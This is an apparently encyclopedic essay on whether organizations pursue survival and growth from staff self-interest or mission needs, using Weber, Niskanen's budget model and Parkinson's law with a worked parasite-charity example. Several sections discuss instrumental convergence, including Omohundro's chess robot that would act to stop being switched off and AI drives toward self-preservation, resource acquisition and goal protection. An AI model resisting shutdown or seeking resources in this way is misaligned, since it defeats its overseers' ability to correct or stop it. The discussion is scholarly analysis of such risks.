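# Why organizations try to survive and grow: staff self-interest or the needs of the mission

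## The question and the ideas it rests on

Organizations tend to work for their own survival, and many also try to grow. Some keep doing so after they have finished the work they were founded to do. Sociologists and economists have long tried to explain this, and since the late 2000s the question has also mattered to artificial intelligence researchers. One of the two main explanations is that an organization has to exist, and usually needs money and people, to do its work. The other is that the people inside it want to keep their jobs.

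Staff self-interest and the needs of the mission are hard to tell apart because both can give an organization reasons to continue. Suppose a charity exists to rid one region of a parasitic disease. It has forty employees, a laboratory and money for three more years. Doctors recorded the last case two years ago, and the board must now decide whether to close. Staying open could serve the mission, since the parasite may return, the laboratory would detect an outbreak early, and a successor would need years to train equally good field staff. The employees have personal reasons to keep the charity open, since all forty will lose their salaries if it closes and the director will lose a position of some standing. Some employees also wrote the briefing papers for the board's meeting.

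The board votes to continue. Both explanations would lead one to expect that vote, so it is no evidence for either over the other.

According to the mission-based account, organizations try to survive and grow because doing so helps them achieve their mission, which here means the purpose they were founded for and excludes their own survival. According to the staff-interest account, they do so because their members gain pay, careers or standing. Neither account requires anyone to lie. The charity's director may sincerely believe that the region needs her laboratory, may also need her salary to pay a mortgage, and may not know which consideration moved her. Both accounts can be true of the same organization, and the question is then how much each motive contributes.

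The two explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. If staff self-interest drives the charity's resistance to closure, that resistance should fade once the health ministry offers every employee an equally good job. If the mission drives it, the offer should make no difference, because the danger of an outbreak is as great as before. If the ministry instead offers to take over the monitoring with its own people and do it just as well, the employees' interest in their jobs is the only remaining reason to keep the charity open. Or a donor might offer to pay for another twenty years on condition that the charity drop parasites and run a museum. Staff who care only about their jobs should want the money, while a board that cares about the mission should mostly refuse it. Growth, like survival, is hard to attribute to one motive, since a bigger budget pays for both more monitoring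 and more promotions.

### Weber on why bureaucracies last

Both ideas appear within a few paragraphs of each other in Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (English translation 1968), a founding work of sociology. The English edition prints them under the heading "The Objective and Subjective Bases of Bureaucratic Perpetuity". Weber, who died in 1920, used "bureaucracy" for any administration by trained, salaried, full-time officials who work in a hierarchy, follow general rules and use written files. He applied the term to companies, churches and political parties as well as the state. He argued that a bureaucracy is among the hardest social structures to destroy once it is fully in place.

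The subjective basis is the official's dependence on the apparatus. A local notable who administers a district as an honour or a sideline can leave easily, but a professional has trained for the work, gives it his full working capacity, and expects promotion and a pension. Weber describes him as chained to his activity "in his entire economic and ideological existence", a small cog that can neither start the machine nor stop it. He shares with every other functionary an interest in keeping the machine running. Weber's younger associate Robert Michels put this interest at the centre of his theory of political parties.

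The objective basis is that the people under the apparatus can neither do without it nor replace it. The apparatus rests on expert training, a division of tasks and long practice in coordinating them. If its work stops, chaos follows, and hastily recruited replacements can hardly bring that chaos under control. Weber thinks it naive to believe that rebels could end a system of rule by destroying its documents, an idea he links to the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin. People would still be in the habit of following the accustomed rules. Commanders rely on that habit when they re-form scattered army units, and so do governments when they restore order after a revolt.

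Weber also concludes that because the apparatus is impersonal, it works for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying enemy needs to replace only the top officials. The rest carry on because this is in everyone's vital interest, above all the enemy's. Bismarck had made his ministers wholly dependent on him, but when he resigned, he was surprised to see them go on running their offices as if someone had merely exchanged one figure in the machine for another. Weber thought that revolutions that build new structures of authority were becoming less and less possible, and that coups d'état were taking their place.

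So the objective basis differs somewhat from the mission-based account. Officials who serve the invader as smoothly as they served the old government are not carrying on for the sake of the original mission. They preserve a capacity that many different masters find useful. The skill of the charity's laboratory and field staff is a reason to keep them working together, but the health ministry could do that by absorbing them, and the charity would then close with its capacity intact. Being hard to replace protects the team and its routines much more than the board, the name or the stated purpose.

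Weber attributed officials' power to get their way more to their knowledge than to their being indispensable. Indispensability was not enough by itself, he points out, since slaves were indispensable to the economies that ran on their labour and had no such power. In his view, the political master is a dilettante facing an expert, and officials widen the gap by keeping what they know secret. The charity's board is in a similar position, since it learns about the risk of an outbreak from people whose jobs depend on their assessment of it.

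Weber also saw how the two motives blend. Officials appeal to "reasons of state", but he thought this ideal was so vague that the bureaucracy's own power interests usually gave it its only usable content, and always decided doubtful cases. He supports this strong claim with argument and historical examples. The officials in those examples were both hard to replace and dependent on their posts, so the examples cannot show how much either condition would matter on its own.

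### Instrumental convergence

The most general form of the mission-based account comes from research on artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

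Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and however the system is built. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so letting someone switch it off scores very badly by the robot's own measure, and the robot will act to prevent it. This argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death. By the same reasoning, the robot in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) seeks more computing power to run its algorithms and more money for chess books and tutors.

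Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states each drive as one conditional sentence and adds that the drives apply to any system trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. For the charity, the sentence would be "If the goal is to keep the region free of the parasite, and closing makes an outbreak more likely, then the charity should try not to close."

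The argument about the robot applies less neatly to the charity than it seems to. The robot's goal is that it should play, so switching it off defeats the goal by definition. The charity's mission is for the region to be in a certain state, which other people might bring about, so whether closing would hurt the mission is a question of fact. If the region has a 95 per cent chance of staying clear with the charity and an 80 per cent chance without it, the charity's survival matters to the mission only because of that 15-point difference, which the board still has to weigh against the cost of keeping the charity open. Omohundro allows exceptions for what he calls perverse goals, such as turning oneself off, and considers them irrelevant to most real systems. But similar goals are quite ordinary among organizations, such as a commission of inquiry with a mandate to report and disband.

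In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and stated it more carefully. He separates final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it values as means. His thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them even if their final goals are very different. These instrumental goals include self-preservation, acquiring resources, better reasoning, better technology and protecting one's goals from change. An agent that places no final value on its own survival would still, under fairly wide conditions, care about it to some degree as a means. The case for acquiring resources depends more on how difficult they are to get or use, and where this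 is very difficult, an agent may do better to leave them alone.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that people feel and sometimes resist. He points out that hardly anyone has an urge to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those aims. An organization could likewise seek to survive because survival helps it pursue its aims, even if nobody in it feels an urge to keep it going.

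The argument applies only to an agent that actually pursues a final goal, and one that reaches some way into the future. Bostrom restated the thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Eric Drexler complains that many later discussions drop this condition and apply the thesis to anything sufficiently intelligent. He argues that a system can reason about goals without acting on any of its own. Organizations can also fail to meet the condition. If a charity's board renews the budget every year out of habit, the mission in its founding documents is not what keeps the charity going.

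The thesis also has a gap, which Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even if a means would help to realize a goal, agents may not pursue it, because they usually have several goals. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, a board may agree that ten more years would do the mission some good and still close the organization so that donors can give to something more urgent. The thesis still holds as a tendency. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests it with decision theory and finds that rationality biases even an agent with randomly chosen desires towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has.

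That last bias distinguishes the two accounts of organizations better than survival does. An agent is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them, so it has reason to resist changes to them. Bostrom considers this in a sense more fundamental than survival. An organization that pursues its mission should therefore protect the mission at least as closely as its own existence. If it instead survives by replacing its original purpose, which sociologists call goal displacement, that favors the staff-interest account, though not decisively. Omohundro observes that a very poor system might accept payment for modifying its goals, and that a defeated one will prefer saving some of them to complete destruction. Similarly, a charity near bankruptcy might take on a donor's unrelated project to keep its laboratory open for the sake of its mission.

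### Identification and selection

Two other explanations don't fit neatly into either account. One is identification, in which members come to value the organization's aims or its continued existence for their own sake. An employee who identifies with the charity would be sorry to see it close even if a better job were waiting. Weber's account allows for this. He held that officials owe loyalty to an impersonal purpose rather than to a master, and he observed that a church, party or enterprise often gives that purpose an ideological halo.

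Selection is the process by which organizations that happen to persist come to make up most of those observed, regardless of what anyone intended. If a hundred charities finish their work and ninety close, a researcher looking twenty years later will find at most the ten that stayed open, and may wrongly conclude that charities never close.

### Why the source of the drive matters for AI

An AI system has no salary or career to protect, and neither does a group of AI agents that hold different roles and work towards a common goal. If organizations try to survive and grow only because of their members' private interests, AI systems should lack that drive. But if pursuing a mission is enough to produce it, AI systems may have it too, and designers would have to counteract it deliberately. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the mission-based view, since its only goal is chess. Whether companies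 are a fair model for AI is disputed.

Identification and selection would each apply differently to AI systems. Drexler argues that developers select AI models for how well they perform useful tasks, not for their own persistence, so he expects no deep-seated survival drive by default. But he grants that language models learn from the writing of people who value their continued existence and pursue power and resources, and that a model can reproduce those patterns when the context activates them. A model could therefore acquire something like a loyal employee's attachment without having a salary or a career.

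## Economic models in which staff interests make an organization grow

Economists gave the staff-interest account a mathematical form in the late 1960s. The best-known version is in Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and he expanded it in the book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, the head of a bureau tries to get the largest budget she can, and the bureau ends up too big.

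Niskanen's term "bureau" covers some organizations outside government. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, quotes Niskanen's book's definition, which includes any nonprofit organization that gets at least part of its money from a regular appropriation or grant. The parasite charity would qualify if it were funded by a yearly grant from the health ministry.

### The budget-maximizing official

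Niskanen says an official may want salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, a bureau that is easy to manage and the ability to make changes. He contends that all of these increase with the bureau's total budget, so an official who wants any of them will try to maximize the budget. The only limit is that the budget must cover the minimum cost of producing the output the official has promised.

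The official's power comes from how the bureau deals with its sponsor, the body that pays for it. The bureau exchanges a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, so the sponsor can't buy by the unit and stop when the next unit isn't worth its price, as a shop's customers can. The sponsor also has nowhere else to buy. Niskanen, who credits the economist Gordon Tullock with this insight, compares the bureau to a monopolist who offers the market all or nothing. The official also knows what each level of output would cost, while the sponsor knows only what each level is worth to it. David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how the bureau exaggerates the cost of every smaller output until it exceeds what that output is worth. The sponsor, like Weber's dilettante facing an expert, can't check the bureau's figures.

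Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, write the model with two curves. The first is the value of an output Q to the sponsor, B = aQ − bQ², which is also the most the sponsor will pay for it. The second is the lowest cost of producing Q, C = cQ + dQ². In the charity example, Q is the number of villages monitored, money is in thousands of dollars, and a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1. Each further village is worth a little less to the ministry than the last, because the charity starts where the parasite is most likely to return, and costs a little more, because it is harder to reach.

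The twentieth village adds 61 to the value of the monitoring and 59 to its cost, while the twenty-first adds 59 to the value and 61 to the cost. So the efficient output, where value exceeds cost by the most, is 20 villages. Monitoring them is worth 1,600 and costs 800, which leaves a surplus of 800. The general formula is Q = (a − c)/[2(b + d)].

The budget-maximizing director promises the largest output whose cost the budget covers, Q = (a − c)/(b + d) = 40, where budget and cost are both 2,400. B keeps rising until Q = a/2b = 50, but 50 villages would cost 3,500 and the budget would be only 2,500. She offers the ministry 40 villages for 2,400 or no monitoring at all, and the ministry accepts because it loses nothing by doing so. The fortieth village adds 21 in value and costs 99. The surplus is zero because losses on the later villages offset the gains on the early ones. An auditor would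 find no waste, since the charity monitors its 40 villages as cheaply as anyone could, but it monitors twice as many as it should.

Conybeare thinks Miller and Moe use the wrong benchmark. In his view, competing suppliers would expand until the value of the last village equalled the average cost per village, which in this example happens at about 27 villages. The charity exceeds both benchmarks.

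Niskanen concluded that the people a bureau serves have little interest in preserving it once it leaves them no net benefit, even if it was founded to serve them. He expected the main interest in continuing it to come from the bureau itself and from the suppliers of its specialized inputs, including employees with skills that nobody else needs. These suppliers earn more from the bureau than they would from a competitive industry.

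The largest budget is therefore also risky, because a ministry that gains nothing from the charity can close it without losing anything. If the director monitored 30 villages at their cost of 1,500, the ministry would be 600 better off than without her, and she would have some protection against a bad year. Niskanen's 1968 model covers a single period and leaves out this risk. A director who plans to stay for twenty years might well accept a smaller budget to make it safer.

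The model also depends on a very passive sponsor. Miller and Moe find it odd that the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the official choose. Niskanen answered that legislatures work through committees, whose members usually want more of the service than their colleagues do, and that the full legislature can only vote yes or no on a committee's proposal. Miller and Moe reply that the committee, rather than the official, then makes the all-or-nothing offer, so the legislature's own organization may be to blame. They add that studies of budgeting had found appropriations committees rather frugal.

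How much the official can extract depends on what happens if the sponsor refuses. Suppose the ministry could get 10 villages from another supplier for their cost of 300. Those villages are worth 900, so the ministry would gain 600 by refusing the director, and she has to offer it at least that gain. The largest budget she can then get is 1,500, for 30 villages. This modest alternative halves the excess without any change in her motives.

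### Greed and devotion can give the same output

The calculation does not depend on the director being selfish. A director who cares nothing for salary or standing and wants only to monitor as many villages as possible will also expand until the money runs out, at 40 villages and a budget of 2,400. Someone who saw only the charity's size, budget and costs could not tell which kind of director was running it.

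Niskanen wrote that budget maximization should be an adequate proxy for the aims even of officials who care little about money and a good deal about making changes in the public interest. He added that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets. According to *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an article on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, he later accepted that some officials are zealots for their bureau's output, and said that he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in the bureaucracy. So the model is less purely a staff-interest account than its reputation suggests.

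The two directors behave differently once monitoring becomes cheap. Suppose a new test kit changes the cost figures to c = 0 and d = 0.25. The budget maximizer stops at 50 villages, because her budget peaks there at 2,500. Those villages cost only 625, which leaves her 1,875 of slack, the part of a budget that exceeds the least cost of producing the output. Miller and Moe give hiring unnecessary staff as an example of how slack is spent. The output maximizer accepts a smaller budget to do more work. She continues to 80 villages, where her budget and cost are both 1,600, so she has no slack.

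Friedman argues that a selfish official wouldn't maximize the budget. He imagines Abe, who has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, and Bernie, who has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. An official can use the slack, the difference between the budget and the least cost of doing the work, for her own purposes. Friedman would therefore replace the budget with slack in Niskanen's model, and he asks whether anyone has proposed this before. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger proposed something close to it in 1974. Their official values both output and the discretionary budget, which is their name for slack. Niskanen himself adopted a more complex set of motives in 1975.

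An official who wants only slack chooses the output at which value exceeds cost by the most, which is the efficient output. She then charges the ministry the full value and keeps the difference. The results for all three directors are:

| The director maximizes | Villages | Budget | Least cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Costly monitoring (c = 20, d = 1)* | | | | |
| Slack | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
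| Budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Output | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| *Cheap monitoring (c = 0, d = 0.25)* | | | | |
| Slack | 40 | 2,400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Budget | 50 | 2,500 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Output | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

In both cases the director who wants resources for her own use monitors the fewest villages, and the one devoted to the work monitors the most. An official of the kind Migué and Bélanger describe, who wants some of each, falls in between. So an organization that does far more than its sponsor would choose, at low cost, looks more like one run by someone devoted to the output than one run by someone seeking her own comfort.

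The output maximizer's budget drops to 1,600 only because the formula for B implies that monitoring more than 50 villages harms the ministry, perhaps by getting in the way of its clinics. That assumption may not hold. If the ministry could ignore the extra reports, the monitoring would still be worth 2,500 to it, and the output maximizer could monitor 100 villages at a cost of 2,500. Both directors would then have the same budget and differ only in slack.

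Slack is hard for an outsider to observe. Niskanen warns that an analyst should expect no help from the bureau, which has no incentive to reveal its least cost or even to find out what it is. The analyst can't detect slack from budgets and output either, because a bureau with slack can spend whatever it gets. He has to work out the least cost from a detailed study of how the bureau produces its output. Even then, some of what he finds may serve the mission. For example, a half-idle laboratory counts as slack if output is measured in villages monitored, even though the spare capacity may be a sensible precaution for containing the next outbreak.

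Niskanen expected new bureaus, and those whose costs have risen, to be careful with money, and older bureaus or those facing a rapid rise in demand to be indifferent to costs. In the model in Wyckoff's *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, officials choose between slack and a larger budget, and rising incomes shift their choice towards slack. He therefore predicts that modern US federal agencies maximize slack. If he is right, staff self-interest in a rich country leads more to waste than to growth.

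### Officials who want different things

In Niskanen's model, one official represents the whole bureau. A year before his article, *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) described officials with several aims. Downs calls two of his five types purely self-interested. Climbers want power, income and prestige above all, and conservers want convenience and security. The other three mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, such as the development of nuclear submarines, advocates to a broader set of functions or a whole organization, and statesmen to society.

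An obituary of Downs in the *New York Times* left out the second group and described all five types as governed by self-interest. Sandford Borins, who writes on public management, objects to this description and counts nine motives in the book, only five of which (power, income, prestige, convenience and security) are purely selfish.

Of climbers and conservers, only climbers want the organization to grow. A climber gains from new senior posts and new subordinates, but if growth stops she can look for a better job elsewhere, so the organization's survival may mean little to her. A conserver mainly wants to keep what she has, so closure would be a disaster for her, but she would also prefer to avoid the new colleagues and procedures that growth brings. The staff-interest account therefore explains growth by the interests of climbers and survival by those of conservers.

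The balance between climbers and conservers changes as an organization ages. Kling summarizes Downs's view in *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*: a fast-growing organization attracts and keeps climbers, and conservers come to dominate once growth slows. Kling saw many climbers at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac when he joined. On this view, the forty people at the charity, two years after the last case, would be mostly conservers and zealots, and both groups would vote to stay open.

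### Growth through promotion

Climbers might keep an organization growing year after year. Niskanen's model, as Conybeare points out, explains only why a bureau is too large at a given time. In that model, the bureau grows further only if demand rises, costs fall or officials gain power over the sponsor.

The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson had described such a process in the 1950s. He proposed that officials try to gain subordinates and avoid rivals. An official with too much work could share it with a colleague, but that colleague might later compete with him for promotion, so he asks for assistants instead. Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, report the figures Parkinson used. The staff of Britain's Colonial Office grew from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, with growth of about 6 per cent a year in peacetime, while the empire it administered shrank.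 Between 1914 and 1928 the number of Admiralty officials rose by around 80 per cent, while the number of navy ships in commission fell from 62 to 20.

Klimek and colleagues turned the idea into equations. In any year a subordinate has a probability p of promotion, and each promoted official receives r new subordinates. A fraction γ of the staff quits, and a fraction q of the subordinates reaches retirement age. If N is the number of subordinates this year, next year's number is

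N × (1 − γ + (r − 1)p) × (1 − q).

The multiplier includes the term (r − 1)p because each promotion takes one person out of the lower rank and brings r people into it. The staff grows exponentially if the multiplier is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Among 100 subordinates, one quits in a year (γ = 0.01), five are promoted (p = 0.05), and each of those five brings in two new subordinates (r = 2), which leaves 104. If a career lasts forty years, retirement removes only about another 0.2 per cent a year, because few people stay in the lower rank that long. The staff therefore grows by almost 4 per cent a year and doubles in less than twenty years. If each promoted official received only one subordinate, the same organization would slowly shrink.

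This formula includes neither the amount of work to be done nor a sponsor. In this model, the organization grows because each official wants a promotion and promotions come with assistants, so nobody has to want the organization itself to be large. But Klimek and colleagues assume this rule without testing it against staff records, and they also assume that someone will always pay for the new posts.

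Parkinson's figures are also weaker evidence of self-interest than they seem. The Colonial Office may not have had less work as the number of colonies fell, because preparing territories for independence also takes officials. Promotion can serve the mission too. In another of their models, Klimek and colleagues assume, as Parkinson did, that officials who stay too long in a junior post become frustrated and less efficient. They consider earlier retirement and more levels of hierarchy as remedies. A director who cared only about fighting the parasite might create senior posts to keep her best field staff from becoming discouraged.

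### Why the sum of staff interests can mislead

Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, questioned whether senior officials want a large organization. He first made this criticism in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), which treats the work of Downs and Niskanen as the foundation of the economic approach, and developed it into the bureau-shaping model in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). His officials are as self-interested as Niskanen's, but they prefer interesting work in a small elite unit close to political power to a large budget, which brings many staff, routine management and the risk of public failure. They may therefore hand the routine work to separate agencies or contractors. The charity's director, for example, might like to leave the villages to a contractor and keep six advisers in an office beside the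 ministry, in which case staff interest would make her organization smaller.

Dunleavy also argued that a larger budget is a collective good within the bureau. An official may spend months fighting for it, but everyone in the bureau benefits. He therefore expected rational officials to put their effort into things that help them personally, such as a better post or more interesting duties. He expected those near the top to have the most influence on what the bureau does. Conybeare mentions a related argument by Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe that competition among officials inside a bureau might remove the incentive to maximize its budget.

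The same reasoning applies to survival. On the staff-interest account, the total that members would lose if their organization closed may be a poor guide to how hard they will fight to keep it open. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) describes the free-rider problem, in which a benefit reaches everyone in a group whether or not they helped to secure it, so each member does best by leaving the effort to the others. If the charity survives, a laboratory technician keeps her job whether or not she campaigned for it.

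If the organization closes, each employee loses her staff rent, which is what she gains from her present job over the best alternative. Suppose that all forty employees have a staff rent of $10,000, for a total of $400,000. A campaign against closure would take effort worth $30,000 and raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. The staff as a whole would benefit, since a fifth of $400,000 is $80,000, which is more than the effort is worth. But an employee who does a fortieth of the work gives up $750 worth of effort and raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 to her. Each employee therefore has a reason not to take part.

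Now suppose that thirty-nine employees have a staff rent of $4,000 each and the director has one of $200,000. The total falls to $356,000, but this second charity campaigns harder than the first. A fifth of the director's rent is $40,000, so she would gain from running the whole campaign alone, and it goes ahead. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

A director who wants the charity to continue can usually have staff write the case for it during working hours, at the charity's expense. Employees who refuse risk losing the jobs they hoped others would save. If the director favors closure, employees who disagree have to organize in their own time. The free-rider problem therefore hinders staff acting without their leaders much more than it hinders the leaders.

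The staff's combined interest in growth still has some influence through acts that take almost no effort. Each employee who drafts a briefing paper can put the risk of an outbreak at the upper end of what the data allow. The employees don't need to coordinate, and forty small exaggerations may mislead a board quite badly.

A leader's stake can also be smaller than one would guess from her salary. A well-known director may have three other job offers, while a 58-year-old technician who has spent her career working on one parasite may have none. A person's staff rent matters in combination with her influence over the decision, and one can be large while the other is small.

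One of Niskanen's proposed reforms would help show whose interests matter. He suggested paying the top 5 per cent of a bureau's staff more if they deliver the same output on a smaller budget. In a charity of forty, that would be two people, and the other thirty-eight would have the same interest in a comfortable budget as before. If the slack in the budget then disappeared, the leaders' interests must have been keeping it there.

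## Survival as a means to the mission: the argument and its conditions

Even if the director of the parasite charity had nothing to lose by its closure, she could still argue for keeping it open. Her argument would need four premises:

1. The mission is unfinished.
2. The charity's work advances the mission.
3. If the charity closed, others would not do that work as well.
4. Keeping the charity open costs the mission less than it brings, counting what the same money and people could do elsewhere.

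If all four are true, closing the charity would set the mission back, so everyone who wants the mission to succeed has a reason to oppose closure, whatever the director earns.

Any of the premises can be false. The parasite may be extinct. It may survive in a form that the charity's tests can't detect, so ten more years of testing would achieve nothing. The ministry's nurses may be ready to run the tests equally well. Or the tests may be useful and nobody else may want to run them, but the money would protect the region better if the ministry spent it on clean water. In each case the mission gives no reason to continue, and a drive to survive that came only from the mission should disappear.

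The second premise also needs a measure of what counts as advancing a mission. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin similarly points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The charity has an obvious measure, the probability that the region stays free of the parasite. A charity founded "to improve health" can much more easily count whatever it does as progress.

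### Comparing the two reasons to survive

Let M be the value the charity would add to the mission in future if it stayed open. Let r be the share of that value that others would deliver if it closed, including anything they achieved with the money and people it released. The mission-based reason to survive is then (1 − r)M. The staff's reason is the total staff rent, S. This doesn't depend on r, because employees who lose their jobs lose the same amount whether or not somebody else monitors the villages.

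Suppose that M is 100 and S is 20. If others would deliver half of the charity's value, the mission-based reason is 50 and the staff's reason is 20, so both favor survival. If others would deliver all of it, the mission-based reason falls to 0 and the staff's stays at 20. If the ministry could achieve 30 per cent more than the charity with the same resources, r is 1.3 and the mission-based reason is −30. Closing would help the mission, but the staff would still lose 20. If the mission is complete, M is 0 whatever the value of r, and the staff's reason is the only one left for survival.

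M measures progress on the mission and S measures money, so a board has to decide how to weigh one against the other. A board that gives a point of M the same weight as a point of S will keep the charity open until r passes 1.2, where a mission-based reason of −20 cancels the staff rent. A board that gives a point of M half the weight of a point of S will keep it open until r reaches 1.4. So an organization that closes when a much better successor appears may still have had staff who cared about their jobs, but whose interest was too small, or had too little influence, to decide the matter.

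### Four observations that separate the accounts

To tell the accounts apart, one has to find cases where one reason changes and the other stays the same. There are four such cases, here with the same figures and with r at 0.5 unless a successor is available:

| What happens | Mission-based reason | Staff rent | Mission-based account predicts | Staff-interest account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
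| The organization completes its mission | 0 | 20 | It closes | It continues, perhaps with a new purpose |
| A better successor appears (r = 1.3) | −30 | 20 | It hands over the work | It resists |
| The leader's private stake ends | 50 | 0 for the leader | The leader resists closure as before | The leader's resistance fades |
| The members are unpaid | 50 | 0, apart from standing | They defend it as hard as paid staff would | They let it go more easily |

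Completed missions give the clearest test, but few missions are clearly completed. Members can also argue that a skilled team should move on to another disease. That may be excellent for the public, and the founders might have approved, but it justifies the organization's survival by a new mission, not the original one. A board that asks donors whether they want to fund the new work and offers them refunds fits the mission-based account better than one that changes the charter and keeps the money.

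For a fair test of the two accounts, the ministry must offer better monitoring than the charity and hire none of its staff. If the ministry hired all forty employees at the same pay, they would have no financial reason to keep the charity open, and the mission would no longer be a reason either. Both accounts would then predict that the charity closes without resistance.

A leader's private stake in the organization's survival may end when she qualifies for a full pension or receives an equally good offer elsewhere. The other employees still have theirs, but she usually has the most influence. However, directors may look for other jobs because they know their charity is failing, so a director who stops resisting closure after getting an offer may be responding to something she learned about M rather than to the offer. The best evidence comes from a change in the leader's stake that is unrelated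 to the organization's prospects.

Volunteers have no salary to lose, though they may enjoy the status of a committee seat. If they keep an organization going after it has completed its mission, neither pay nor the mission can explain why. The remaining explanations are status, enjoyment of one another's company, and identification with the organization.

All four tests are harder when people are sincerely wrong about r. Suppose the ministry would do the work as well as the charity, so that r is 1, but the charity's staff believe it is 0.7. By their estimate, the mission-based reason to survive is 30, so they resist the handover and sincerely say they are protecting the villages. If they underestimate the ministry because their jobs are at stake, self-interest causes their resistance even though none of them is thinking about a salary.

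One way to detect such a bias is to ask people who know the work but have no job to lose, such as retired field staff. Another is to guarantee every employee an equally good job and ask them again. If the staff's estimate of r then rises from 0.7 to 1, with no new information about the ministry, concern for their jobs was probably distorting it. If it stays at 0.7, they may be right about the ministry, or they may be too attached to the charity to judge. A ministry official who wants the charity's budget also has a reason to overrate the ministry's nurses.

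Bias can affect staff's judgment more easily when the facts are uncertain. Nobody can observe how well an untested successor would perform, so staff can doubt for years that it would do well. It is harder to keep doubting that a disease has disappeared after several independent laboratories have looked for it and found nothing. Resistance to closing after the mission is plainly complete is therefore stronger evidence of a motive other than the mission than resistance to a successor.

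### Why growth needs a separate argument

The decision to survive depends on everything the organization does, while the decision to grow depends only on the work it would add. Suppose that doubling the charity's budget would add only 30 to its mission value, because the villages it doesn't yet monitor are at low risk, while the ministry's clinics could add 45 with the same money. For the extra work r is 1.5, and the mission-based reason to grow is (1 − 1.5) × 30, or −15. The reason to survive is still 50. A director who cared only about the mission would defend the charity's existence and turn down the larger budget.

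Growing and then closing can also serve the mission best. Suppose the charity could control the parasite indefinitely for $1 million a year, or exterminate it in three years for $4 million a year. Extermination would cost $12 million, the same as twelve years of control. A board committed to the mission would expand the charity quickly, exterminate the parasite and close. Downs's climbers would like this plan only for the three years of expansion, and his conservers would dislike it from the start. An organization that grows quickly and then closes by choice is therefore hard to explain by its members' wish to keep their jobs.

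The case for survival justifies some growth. A charity that could lose its grant in a bad year needs a reserve, and the mission justifies saving for one. But the justification ends once the reserve covers the bad years the board can reasonably expect.

### Objections to instrumental convergence

Philosophers have objected to the general thesis behind the mission-based account, and some of their objections apply to organizations better than others. Thorstad's point that agents may not pursue a useful means depends on their having several goals. Gallow argues that even an agent with a single goal may not pursue it, because doing so has drawbacks. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

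This objection applies fully to organizations, and it is the reason for the fourth premise, about costs. Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent machine would acquire resources so easily that costs would hardly matter. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, and the thesis was supposed to hold for almost any desires. We have to guess less about a charity, because its mission is written down and its accounts record what it spends.

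Gallow's more technical results concern an agent whose desires nobody knows. He treats those desires as random draws, with no outcome more likely to please the agent than any other. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options. With three or more options, some biases appear, including one towards choices that leave more choices for later. In one of his examples, an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent is equally likely to want any of them most, the first is its favorite one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten.

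A board that isn't sure whether the parasite will return is in a similar position. It can still close the charity next year, but the laboratory would be hard to rebuild after closing. That is a good reason to wait, but the board could give it every year. And Gallow shows that a preference for having more choices isn't a preference for survival. In another example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. An agent biased towards more choices is likely to play, because each time it survives it faces the same choice again. A charity might similarly stake its whole reserve on a vaccine trial that would open up many new projects if it worked.

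He finds no general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources. This weakens the claim that organizations must seek survival whatever their goals. But we can infer little from this finding about any one charity, because founders don't choose missions at random. Many choose a mission because the work will take decades.

Thorstad objects that even if agents are likely to pursue power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Similarly, if the charity's board tries to keep the organization alive, it doesn't follow that the board would do so by any means, including forging reports of new cases. A very large M doesn't justify that inference by itself. Most people who would write a fundraising letter for a good cause wouldn't forge a medical record for it.

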